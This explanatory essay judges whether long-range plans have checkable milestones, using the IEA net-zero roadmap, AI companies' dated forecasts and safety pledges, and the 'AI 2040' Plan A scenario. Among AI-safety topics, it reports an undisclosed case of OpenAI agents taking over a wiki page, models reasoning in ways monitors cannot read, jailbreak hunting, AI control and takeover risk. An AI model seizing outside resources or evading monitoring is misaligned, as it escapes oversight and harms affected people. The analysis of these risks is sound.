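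The planner then puts the conditions in order, usually by working out how long each one takes. If a car lasts about 15 years, the last petrol car must be sold by about 2035 for petrol cars to be off the roads by 2050. The roadmap uses the 2035 date. It also sets 2040 as the date for the world's electricity to reach net zero, since an electric car's emissions depend on the power that charges it. Because coal plants last for decades, the roadmap allows no new ones to be approved without carbon capture from 2021.

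Each condition then needs a measurable indicator. "More solar power" became 630 gigawatts of new solar capacity a year by 2030, which the agency compared to building the world's largest solar park roughly every day. The full roadmap has more than 400 milestones.

The last step is to look for conflicts between the conditions and for tasks that nobody has taken on. For example, the IEA found that a plan to eliminate most oil use would make the remaining buyers more dependent on a few sellers. Production would become concentrated among the cheapest producers, and the share supplied by OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would rise from about 37% to 52%.

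The missing actors are a bigger problem. The IEA can't build a wind farm or ban a boiler, and it leaves each country to design its own strategy. Together, the countries would have to install 630 gigawatts of solar, but the global figure isn't divided into national shares.

### How the pathway stands in 2026

The roadmap's nearer milestones are now due or close enough to compare with what has happened. *Net Zero by 2050* (McGlade and Goodson, 2021) gives the target for electric cars, and Energy Advice Hub's *Landmark report sets out key milestones to net zero by 2050* gives the one for boilers. The recent figures come from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) for solar, the IEA's *Technology* (2026) for wind, Electrek (2026) for cars, and EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* for energy efficiency.

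| Milestone in the 2021 roadmap | Due | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| No new sales of fossil-fuel boilers | 2025 | Missed; most countries still allow them |
| 630 GW of solar added a year | 2030 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 390 GW of wind added a year | 2030 | About 160 GW in 2025 |
| Electric cars make up 60% of sales | 2030 | About 25% in 2025 |
| Energy efficiency improves by 4% a year | Average to 2030 | About 1% in 2024, 1.8% in 2025 |
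| No new combustion-engine cars | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Net-zero electricity worldwide | 2040 | Not yet due |

Solar has almost reached its target five years early. Wind additions would have to grow by nearly 20% every year to reach theirs. Efficiency is furthest behind. Annual improvements would now have to average about 5% over the last five years for the 2024 to 2030 average to reach 4%.

Total emissions matter more than any of these. According to the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*, which describes the November 2025 update of the pathway, the energy sector emitted 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and would have to cut that to about 18 billion by 2035, or by roughly 6.6% every year. The IEA reports that emissions instead rose by around 0.4% in 2025, which raised the required cut to about 7.2% a year. Emissions fell by only about 5% in 2020, when the pandemic shut down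 much of the world economy.

The update also changed the end state. The agency now considers warming above 1.5°C inevitable. In the new version, warming peaks at about 1.65°C around 2050 and falls back below 1.5°C by 2100, partly because people remove carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that are expensive and unproven at scale. Earlier editions allowed at most a limited overshoot, and the IEA acknowledges that this one goes beyond that. *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the peak has risen again in this year's edition, to 1.7°C.

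Revising a plan when the facts change is sensible, and the IEA was open about it. But the pathway kept its name and its 2050 deadline, so someone who read only the headlines could easily think the goal had stayed the same. Keeping a copy of the original backcast helps anyone who uses it to judge progress see what has changed.

### Five tests of a checkable milestone

A *checkable milestone* passes five tests:

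- **Indicator.** What will someone measure?
- **Threshold.** What result counts as success?
- **Date.** By when?
- **Independent verifier.** Who will measure it, other than the people who have to deliver it?
- **Consequence.** What happens if they miss it, and who makes that happen?

The solar milestone passes the first three easily. It does fairly well on the fourth, because the IEA doesn't build solar farms and other bodies also keep count, though their counts don't always agree. The IEA counted 800 gigawatts of new renewable capacity of all kinds in 2025. Casey (2026), in *IRENA: Global renewable capacity additions must double*, reports that the International Renewable Energy Agency wants yearly additions to "almost double" to 1,200 gigawatts, which implies a current figure of little more than 600. A good milestone therefore specifies whose count will be used.

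The solar milestone fails the fifth test because no government or company promised the 630 gigawatts, and nobody pays a fine or loses a permit if the world falls short.

To see how to improve a much weaker milestone, suppose a city council promises to "move away from gas heating as quickly as is practical".

| Test | The promise as it stands | A repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Could be boilers, homes or the amount of gas burned | Heat pumps as a share of all heating systems installed in homes |
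| Threshold | Any "move away" | At least 80% |
| Date | "As quickly as is practical" | The calendar year 2030 |
| Independent verifier | None | The national statistics office, using installers' records |
| Consequence | None | The council issues no permits for new gas boilers from July 2031 |

The council could clearly break the revised promise, unlike the original, which it could keep by replacing a single boiler. But the revision doesn't show that 80% is the right figure. To justify that figure, the council would have to work backwards from the year when it wants the last gas boiler removed.

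A milestone is also stronger if the people who would suffer the consequence of missing it can't easily get that consequence postponed. EU law fines carmakers €95 per car sold for each gram of carbon dioxide per kilometre by which their new cars' average emissions exceed a limit. In 2025, when several carmakers were facing heavy fines, the EU let them meet the limit as an average over three years, which gave them more time to reach the target.

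### What a list of milestones leaves out

#### The odds that everything works

Backcasts tend to look more achievable than they are because readers judge the steps one at a time. Suppose a future depends on five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance that all five are met is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For that chance to reach 50%, each condition would need about an 87% chance. With 400 independent conditions, even a 99% chance for each leaves less than a 2% chance of meeting them all.

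Real conditions are rarely independent. Cheap batteries help both electric cars and solar power, so if one succeeds, the other is more likely to. If the five conditions always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 80%. Success with one condition can also make another less likely. Millions of new electric cars need more electricity, which makes it harder to close the last coal plants. In the worst case, exactly one of the five always fails, so the chance that all hold is zero even though each still has an 80% chance of holding. A planner who multiplies the odds should say how the conditions affect one another.

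#### Conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

Even if all five hold, the wanted future may not arrive, because the planner may have overlooked a sixth, so the 33% is an upper limit. The energy figures for 2025 are a small-scale example. The world came within 4% of the solar target for 2030, but emissions still rose because demand for energy grew and sources other than solar helped to meet it.

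The opposite mistake is to treat a chosen step as a necessary one. Reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 requires power stations to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but it doesn't strictly require 390 gigawatts of new wind power a year, since more nuclear or solar power could fill some of the gap. Missing the wind target is a reason to look for a substitute, and a reason to give up only if there isn't one. A careful backcast shows which milestones have substitutes.

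#### Gaming the indicator

People who are judged by a number have a reason to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more. The indicator, threshold and date were all clear, and regulators could impose large penalties. Independent researchers caught the company by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, which the official test did not cover.

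Solar capacity has a milder version of this weakness. A developer can add a gigawatt of panels to the total before the grid can carry all their power. One remedy is to use two indicators that are hard to game at the same time, such as installed capacity and the electricity customers receive. Another is to let the verifier choose some of the measurements without warning.

#### The wrong destination

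The five tests don't cover whether anybody should want the end state. Surveyors could have measured the progress of Cecil Rhodes's railways and mines in southern Africa precisely, but to the Black majority those measurements would only have shown how quickly they were losing their land. Similarly, 65% of Americans told Blue Rose that they opposed a world without work, and even a perfect set of milestones for reaching one would be of little use to them.

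This is the best argument for inviting more people into a backcast. If the residents of a river basin choose the end state, they may at least want the milestones that follow from it. But they have to be invited before anyone fixes the end state, because after that they can only discuss how to reach it.

### Do backcasts change decisions?

When Quist began his thesis, most evaluations of backcasting described the method, its immediate results, or what participants had learned soon afterwards. One looked at Dutch projects three years after they ended, but none covered five years or more. So he followed up three Dutch exercises, on protein foods, household nutrition and rural land use, five to ten years later.

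Quist reports "considerable differences" in how far people continued the work of such exercises after five or ten years. He also cites the Dutch researcher Philip Vergragt's warning that sharing a vision is not enough to make people carry it out. Organisers need to understand what each participant stands to gain from joining the exercise and from acting on it afterwards.

The protein project shows how modest the effects could be. Its vision was that new protein foods would replace 40% of meat by 2040. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) report that it involved 30 researchers and nine institutes, had funding from the Dutch government and companies, and produced "some spin-off". A new research project or product would count as spin-off without showing that the backcast changed any decision by a minister or company director.

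Quist was also not fully independent. He had worked on meat alternatives in the Dutch programme in 1994 and later ran a backcast on household nutrition. Vergragt, who helped bring the method to the Netherlands, supervised the thesis, and Robinson sat on the examining committee. Their experience probably made the study better informed, but all three had reasons to hope that backcasting worked.

The IEA's roadmap reached much more powerful people. The British government asked for it before hosting the 2021 UN climate talks, and at the 2023 talks countries called for tripling renewable capacity and doubling the rate of efficiency improvements by 2030. The efficiency goal is about 4% a year, as in the roadmap. This is decent evidence that a backcast can help set the terms of an international agreement, though other bodies were campaigning for similar goals.

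It is weaker evidence about what governments and companies then did. In September, the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies, banks and environmental groups, published its own scorecard. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) attributes the growth of clean technologies to their increasingly making economic sense, and finds fast progress only in sectors where they already do. Solar would probably have come close to its milestone without a roadmap, because panels became so cheap. Efficiency needed governments to act when markets did not, and it is improving at less than half the promised rate. EconoTimes reports that the IEA now expects renewable capacity to reach 2.6 times its 2022 level by 2030 and to triple about two years late.

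At this November's climate talks in Antalya, countries considered another target, for electricity to supply 35% of the world's energy by 2035. Evans reports that they failed to adopt it.

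## Have the companies kept their dated promises?

Some of the dates that AI companies set have passed, so their claims can be scored like energy milestones. The scoring is rougher because most of the evidence about the results comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how far AI agents have taken over its research work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists safety goals that the company has finished or changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, are changing direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives an outside view, scoring 18 months of forecasts by company leaders, researchers and others.

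Most of the thirteen well-known claims in the table are forecasts or goals rather than promises in the strict sense. Missing a forecast or goal doesn't necessarily mean that the person who stated it was dishonest.

| Group | Claim | Due | Result by 5 December 2026 | Source for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No latest date | Not shown by his full definition | OpenAI |
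| Capability | Amodei, March 2025: in three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About right at Anthropic, wrong for software in general | Axios |
| Capability | Amodei, March 2025: in 12 months, AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Arguable at Anthropic, wrong in general | The Straits Times |
| Capability | Altman, June 2025: 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met | Todd |
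| Capability | Altman, October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI |
| Capability | Altman, June 2025: "robots that can do tasks in the real world" may arrive in 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Safety | OpenAI, July 2023: "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | July 2027 | Unsolved; OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 | OpenAI |
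| Safety | OpenAI, July 2023: "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for that work | July 2027 | Not delivered, according to former staff | Press reports, May 2024 |
| Safety | Amodei, April 2025: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | Start or end of 2027 | Not met so far | Lindsey |
| Safety | Anthropic, February 2026: an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that "matches or exceeds" its outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met early, by Anthropic's own assessment | Anthropic |
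| Benefits | Amodei, October 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology in "5-10 years" | 5–10 years after powerful AI | The period has not clearly begun | None yet |
| Benefits | Altman, June 2025: intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | The 2030s | Not yet due | None yet |
| Benefits | Suleyman, November 2025: "cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040" | End of 2039 | Not yet due | None yet |

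### Capability

Altman's forecast of novel insights was vague, but it is the clearest success. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. Formally validating the result could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Hardly anyone expected this. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for a feat of this kind. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

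In October 2025, OpenAI set a 2026 goal of building an AI research intern, and Altman also announced a "true automated AI researcher" for March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

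OpenAI's most quoted evidence is that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Time that agents spend on dead ends also counts towards the total.

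Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July, though an AI system did the grading. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed human intervention at least once, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days. The claim could still be true, because the definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had already told a reporter that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. It seems fair to count the goal as met, but no outsider has checked it.

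Amodei's forecasts about code, made at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, are hard to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant. That October he said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, and in January 2026 Axios gave the same figure for the programming behind Anthropic's products. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic". He was therefore right about his own company, or at most a few months early, but wrong about the industry. Google, which was not slow to adopt AI, told investors in October 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its code.

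The second half of the forecast was that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026. Anthropic's share filing put Claude's contribution at over 90% in September, six months after the deadline. That could count as "essentially all" if the figure was far enough above 90%.

Unlike the other dates, Amodei's date for powerful AI can't be missed, because he also allowed for "much longer", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* noted at the time. Lockwood, who keeps notes on executives' predictions, records that Amodei was giving a range of 2026 to 2027 in January 2025.

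AI now meets part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, since it can prove unsolved theorems. But the definition also requires AI to work alone for days or weeks at a time, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents often need help within a single day. Amodei could have made his forecast checkable by adding a probability, such as a 30% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2026. Nobody could judge his accuracy from one such forecast, but they could from ten.

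### Safety

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the research.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff told reporters that the team never received anything close to the 20%. OpenAI still does alignment research elsewhere in the company and has until July 2027 to meet the larger goal, but it doesn't seem close. In September, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned recursive self-improvement,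 and that it couldn't assume safety would keep pace with capability.

The computing pledge deserves more attention than the four-year goal because a company can decide how to use its own chips but can't guarantee a scientific breakthrough. Of the thirteen claims, this is the only one that OpenAI or Anthropic could have kept just by choosing to, and former staff say that OpenAI didn't keep it. The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, since it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, which would be a much smaller share of what it has now.

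OpenAI could have let people check whether it kept its promise by publishing figures on the processors it uses for alignment research. It already publishes similar figures for its models. In September, it reported that after new security restrictions in August, the share of processors working on its Astra models fell by 59.2% in a week, while use by other models rose by 17.2%.

The report also promised openness about progress and risk. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged only days earlier that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page. The company had not disclosed the incident.

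#### Can anyone detect "most" problems?

Amodei set Anthropic's interpretability goal in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped researchers could examine a model somewhat as doctors scan a brain, and find signs of lying, power-seeking or other flaws that its behaviour didn't reveal.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities. The team had mainly been trying to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

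Anthropic may still be pursuing Amodei's goal under its new research priorities. His goal was to detect problems, and a researcher may be able to do that without fully explaining the model. The new priorities include monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, which is arguably closer to what Amodei wanted than the old research was. Lindsey reports that tools for translating this activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they fall short of "reliably detect".

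The task is also getting harder. Researchers can catch some problems by reading the reasoning a model writes down, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Even if the tools improve quickly, it is unclear how anyone would show that they had met the goal. To know that a test finds most problems, a researcher needs to know how many there are, including those the test missed. One way around this is for one team to plant flaws in a model and another to look for them, but the percentage found would apply only to the kinds of flaw the first team thought to plant.

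#### A safety goal that Anthropic met

The jailbreak goal avoids this difficulty. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and Anthropic runs a *bug bounty* that pays outsiders for finding them. In February 2026, the company set out to build an in-house method by 1 January 2027 that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the bounty participants combined. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding.

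Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties it had run between April and September on its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal only required beating another group of searchers, so the company didn't need to know how many jailbreaks exist. Anthropic did the comparison itself, and the hunters it paid may be less capable than a hostile government. But the goal has an indicator, a threshold and a date, so it passes more of the five tests of a checkable milestone than anything else in the safety group.

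### Benefits to people

None of the benefit claims is due yet, so the public cannot yet check the claims it probably cares about most. The capability claims mostly concern the next few months or years, while the benefits are predicted for the 2030s or after an event that nobody is responsible for declaring. The later dates don't mean the companies are hiding anything. A medicine takes longer to reach patients than a model takes to reach customers, and Altman and Amodei have much less control over hospitals than over their own products.

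The economic figures don't settle the matter either. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. But he reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July, which superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had not expected them to exceed by the end of 2026. Customers evidently find the products useful, which is some benefit, but a different one from curing a disease.

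### Have the companies kept capability dates more often?

It looks that way, but thirteen claims are too few to establish it. Four of the capability claims have reached their deadlines: two about code, one about novel insights and one about the research intern. The companies got all four right if "the code" means Anthropic's code and "over 90%" is close enough to all of it, but only two of them if "the code" means the world's code.

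Only one safety claim is due by the start of January, and Anthropic has already met it, so on a strict count the safety record is one out of one. A critic could reasonably object that the other three are in poor shape and count them as failures now. That would make the record four out of four for capability and one out of four for safety, the comparison most favourable to the idea that companies keep capability dates and miss safety dates. Even then, if five successes fell at random among the eight claims, all four capability claims would succeed about one time in 14. With the stricter reading of the code forecasts, capability leads by only two successes to one, and chance would produce a lead at least that large half the time.

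These sums also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the claims as independent. Both code forecasts came from one answer, and both Superalignment claims from one announcement. People also remember some claims better than others. A broken pledge stays in the news for years, while few people outside the field noticed that Anthropic had finished its jailbreak system.

There are still good reasons to expect a difference. Customers pay for capability, so a company that falls behind loses money quickly. Capability is also easier to recognise than safety. A proof is either right or wrong, but a safety researcher who finds no problems may have a safe model or a bad test. How a company words a goal also seems to matter, as well as what the goal is about. Anthropic's jailbreak goal was narrow and had a known opponent, and the company met it in under eight months, while OpenAI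 gave itself four years to solve a problem whose solution nobody knows how to recognise.

#### Todd's wider check

Todd covers many more capability forecasts, and his results support the first half of the comparison. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code at his own company fits this rule well.

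Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on a test of competitive programming by the same date, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

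He also checks *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers thought wildly fast. Its authors have since estimated that events moved 70–90% as fast as it described, so a year in the scenario has taken about 13 to 17 months.

Todd had already argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that the optimists did well. But he gives the numbers, and he reports that his own forecasts, though better than most, were too slow. A more important limit is that the forecasts he counted concern test scores, revenue and how widely people use AI, not whether a company would solve alignment or whether patients would live longer. His results are a good reason to take the next date an executive gives for an AI capability seriously, perhaps with up to a year added, but they don't justify the same trust in a date for safety.

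### What happens when a company misses?

Usually very little happens when a company breaks a dated promise. Journalists can complain and staff can leave, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. But most of the thirteen claims have no stated consequence, so any consequence would have to come from the law.

#### Charters and public-benefit status

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It suggested an unusually specific trigger for such a promise, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge which rivals were careful enough and how close they were, and the charter gave nobody else the right to enforce the promise.

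A company's legal form might bind it more tightly than a dated promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. OpenAI became one on the same day that it announced the research-intern goal, according to Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

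The duty to "balance" is legally weak. Under Delaware's statute, directors generally meet it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't reach a decision that no sensible person would approve. Moving a safety deadline by two years would easily meet that standard. Only shareholders can sue over the balance under the statute, even though Anthropic's purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. They need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million.

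As a safeguard, Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. If he is right, the founders set Anthropic's safety goals and are also best placed to punish a failure to meet them.

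#### The lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI tested whether a mission can bind a company. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it roughly $38 million. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to develop AI for humanity's benefit when they turned OpenAI towards profit. Musk owns a competing AI company, so his motives were mixed at best, but the legal question was still interesting.

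No court decided whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise or broken it. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the company's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. In May 2026 OpenAI won when a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

State officials achieved more without a trial. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on conditions. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep the power to appoint the company's directors, and on questions of safety and security those directors would have to consider only the mission, not the shareholders. These conditions are more useful than the mission statement because public officials can enforce them in court, but they set no date by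 which OpenAI must solve any problem.

#### What investors can sue over

Securities law is stricter, but it protects only investors' money. American law gives companies a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Congress created it in 1995 because companies were keeping quiet about the future for fear of lawsuits. Investors who sue over a failed forecast will generally lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They will also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

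Congress excluded first share offerings from the safe harbour because buyers know least about a company that has never sold shares to the public. It also limited the protection to companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator.

Anthropic, for example, announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration document for its offering. Anthropic (2026) gave no price or number of shares and stated that it was not offering to sell anything, since the law restricts how a company can promote its shares at that stage. It filed the public version on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic couldn't rely on the 1995 safe harbour for any forecast in that document. Investors who lost money over a seriously misleading statement in it wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

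Even so, a vision that fails to come true isn't necessarily misleading. In a 2015 case about the drug-services company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undermine the basis a reasonable investor would assume it had. If a company wrote in its prospectus that it expected interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027, while its own researchers were reporting that their tools were far from ready, investors might have a case over the omission. They wouldn't have one if the researchers had shared the company's optimism and been wrong.

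Warnings can also protect a company. Under a rule courts developed before 1995, specific cautions can keep a forecast from being misleading, and companies can still use that rule to defend an initial public offering. This gives a company a legal reason to describe its dangers fully. The passage on catastrophe for humanity in Anthropic's list of risks may be sincere, but it would also help the company's lawyers defend its forecasts.

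Now that Anthropic is public, its later forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour, but the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also carry more legal risk than before. In 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. A personal website offers no more protection than a Twitter account if investors rely on what an executive writes there. Amodei could still write that AI may cure most diseases within ten years and not be liable if he was wrong. He would face more legal risk if he wrote that Anthropic had met a safety goal when he knew it hadn't.

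## Which plans already work backwards from a good outcome?

OpenAI's four-year alignment goal set an outcome and a deadline but included few steps for getting there. The most detailed published steps come from outside the companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, calls this plan Plan A and presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

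The story runs forwards in time, but its assumptions were chosen to make it end well. America makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else behave realistically, which includes trying to cheat. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, called the result an "optimistic forecast" and complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the story, responded with a supplement that separates the two.

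### Why 2040?

The plan's goal is a world in which superintelligence is aligned and no single company or country controls it. People would still make policy, but in a limited form of handover, aligned AI systems would make the final decision on a few matters, such as whether anyone may launch nuclear weapons.

The group most clearly worked backwards from this world in choosing the date. Solving alignment takes time. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, says that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

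But a deal can't last forever either. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives three reasons. First, arms treaties collapse. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted about thirty years, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted about two. Second, a government that hid 1.5% of its chips might build something dangerous in a little over a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university laboratory could train a dangerous model. The plan therefore has roughly ten years, which is too short for human researchers to do the alignment work themselves, so it has to let AI systems do most of it.

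### The deal and its dates

| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Presidential candidates campaign on bold plans for AI |
| 2029 | Washington and Beijing agree to slow down; large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in jointly audited data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" |
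| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI that matches top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |
| 2040 | Aligned AI takes over its limited powers, and superintelligence follows |

The two governments wouldn't need to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the huge electricity use of existing data centres would help them find the older chips. The group estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of the total. Engineers would need one to two years to prepare the monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the first equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars.

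The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that companies publish nearly all their research but keep secret some of the training data and the models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Ordinary customers' conversations would mostly stay private. To prevent theft of the weights, the plan would limit research data centres to sending out about one megabyte per second and make a public copy of everything they send. Alexander says a theft would take decades at that speed, but that is true only for a model of several hundred terabytes. Stealing a 30-terabyte model would take about a year, although the thief would have to outbid everyone else for the connection and hide the weights in a public record.

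Publishing research also helps secret projects. The authors guess that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak to those projects, compared with about 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation. If the research stayed secret, officials would have to take most of their technical advice from employees of the companies they regulate.

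A country that cheated would lose its data centres. America would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so each could easily destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them permission to continue. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a similar idea in 2025, and Hendrycks complained in the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* that the scenario didn't credit them.

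Kokotajlo and his coauthors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Those figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. According to Lawfare, he has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

### How the plan would solve alignment

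Companies would start with *control*, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The systems would work in sealed data centres while AI from rival companies and countries watched them, and teams of people would constantly try to break the defences. There, companies would train expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of copies would then do alignment research and design successors that people could understand or even prove safe. If this work failed, the pause could continue.

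A separate alignment roadmap has more precise thresholds but a worse expected outcome. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan written for Plan C, in which a single responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The company prepares until AI makes its research labour three times as productive. It then keeps improving its models until they could manage all further AI development if they were aligned. At that point it pauses, uses most of its lead to make the models trustworthy, and then hands AI development over to them. The roadmap's authors call it "a very rough draft" and think its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

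An outsider with access to the company could try to measure the threefold speed-up. The threshold for pausing is much harder to apply, because someone has to judge whether a system could do a job that nobody has yet let it do. The condition for ending the process is similarly hard to apply. Alexander writes that people would hand over power once they were "very certain" that the AI was fully aligned, and nobody has a test for that. One of the scenario's authors conceded on the Alignment Forum that AI wise enough to settle deep questions of value may not come about by default, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

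### The objections

Tom Davidson's objection is the most damaging because it uses the group's own numbers. His *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Software progress pauses around 2030, but the world keeps building chips, so computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times (5²) faster than in 2030. In 2040 it would be 625 times (5⁴) faster, so a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 14 hours.

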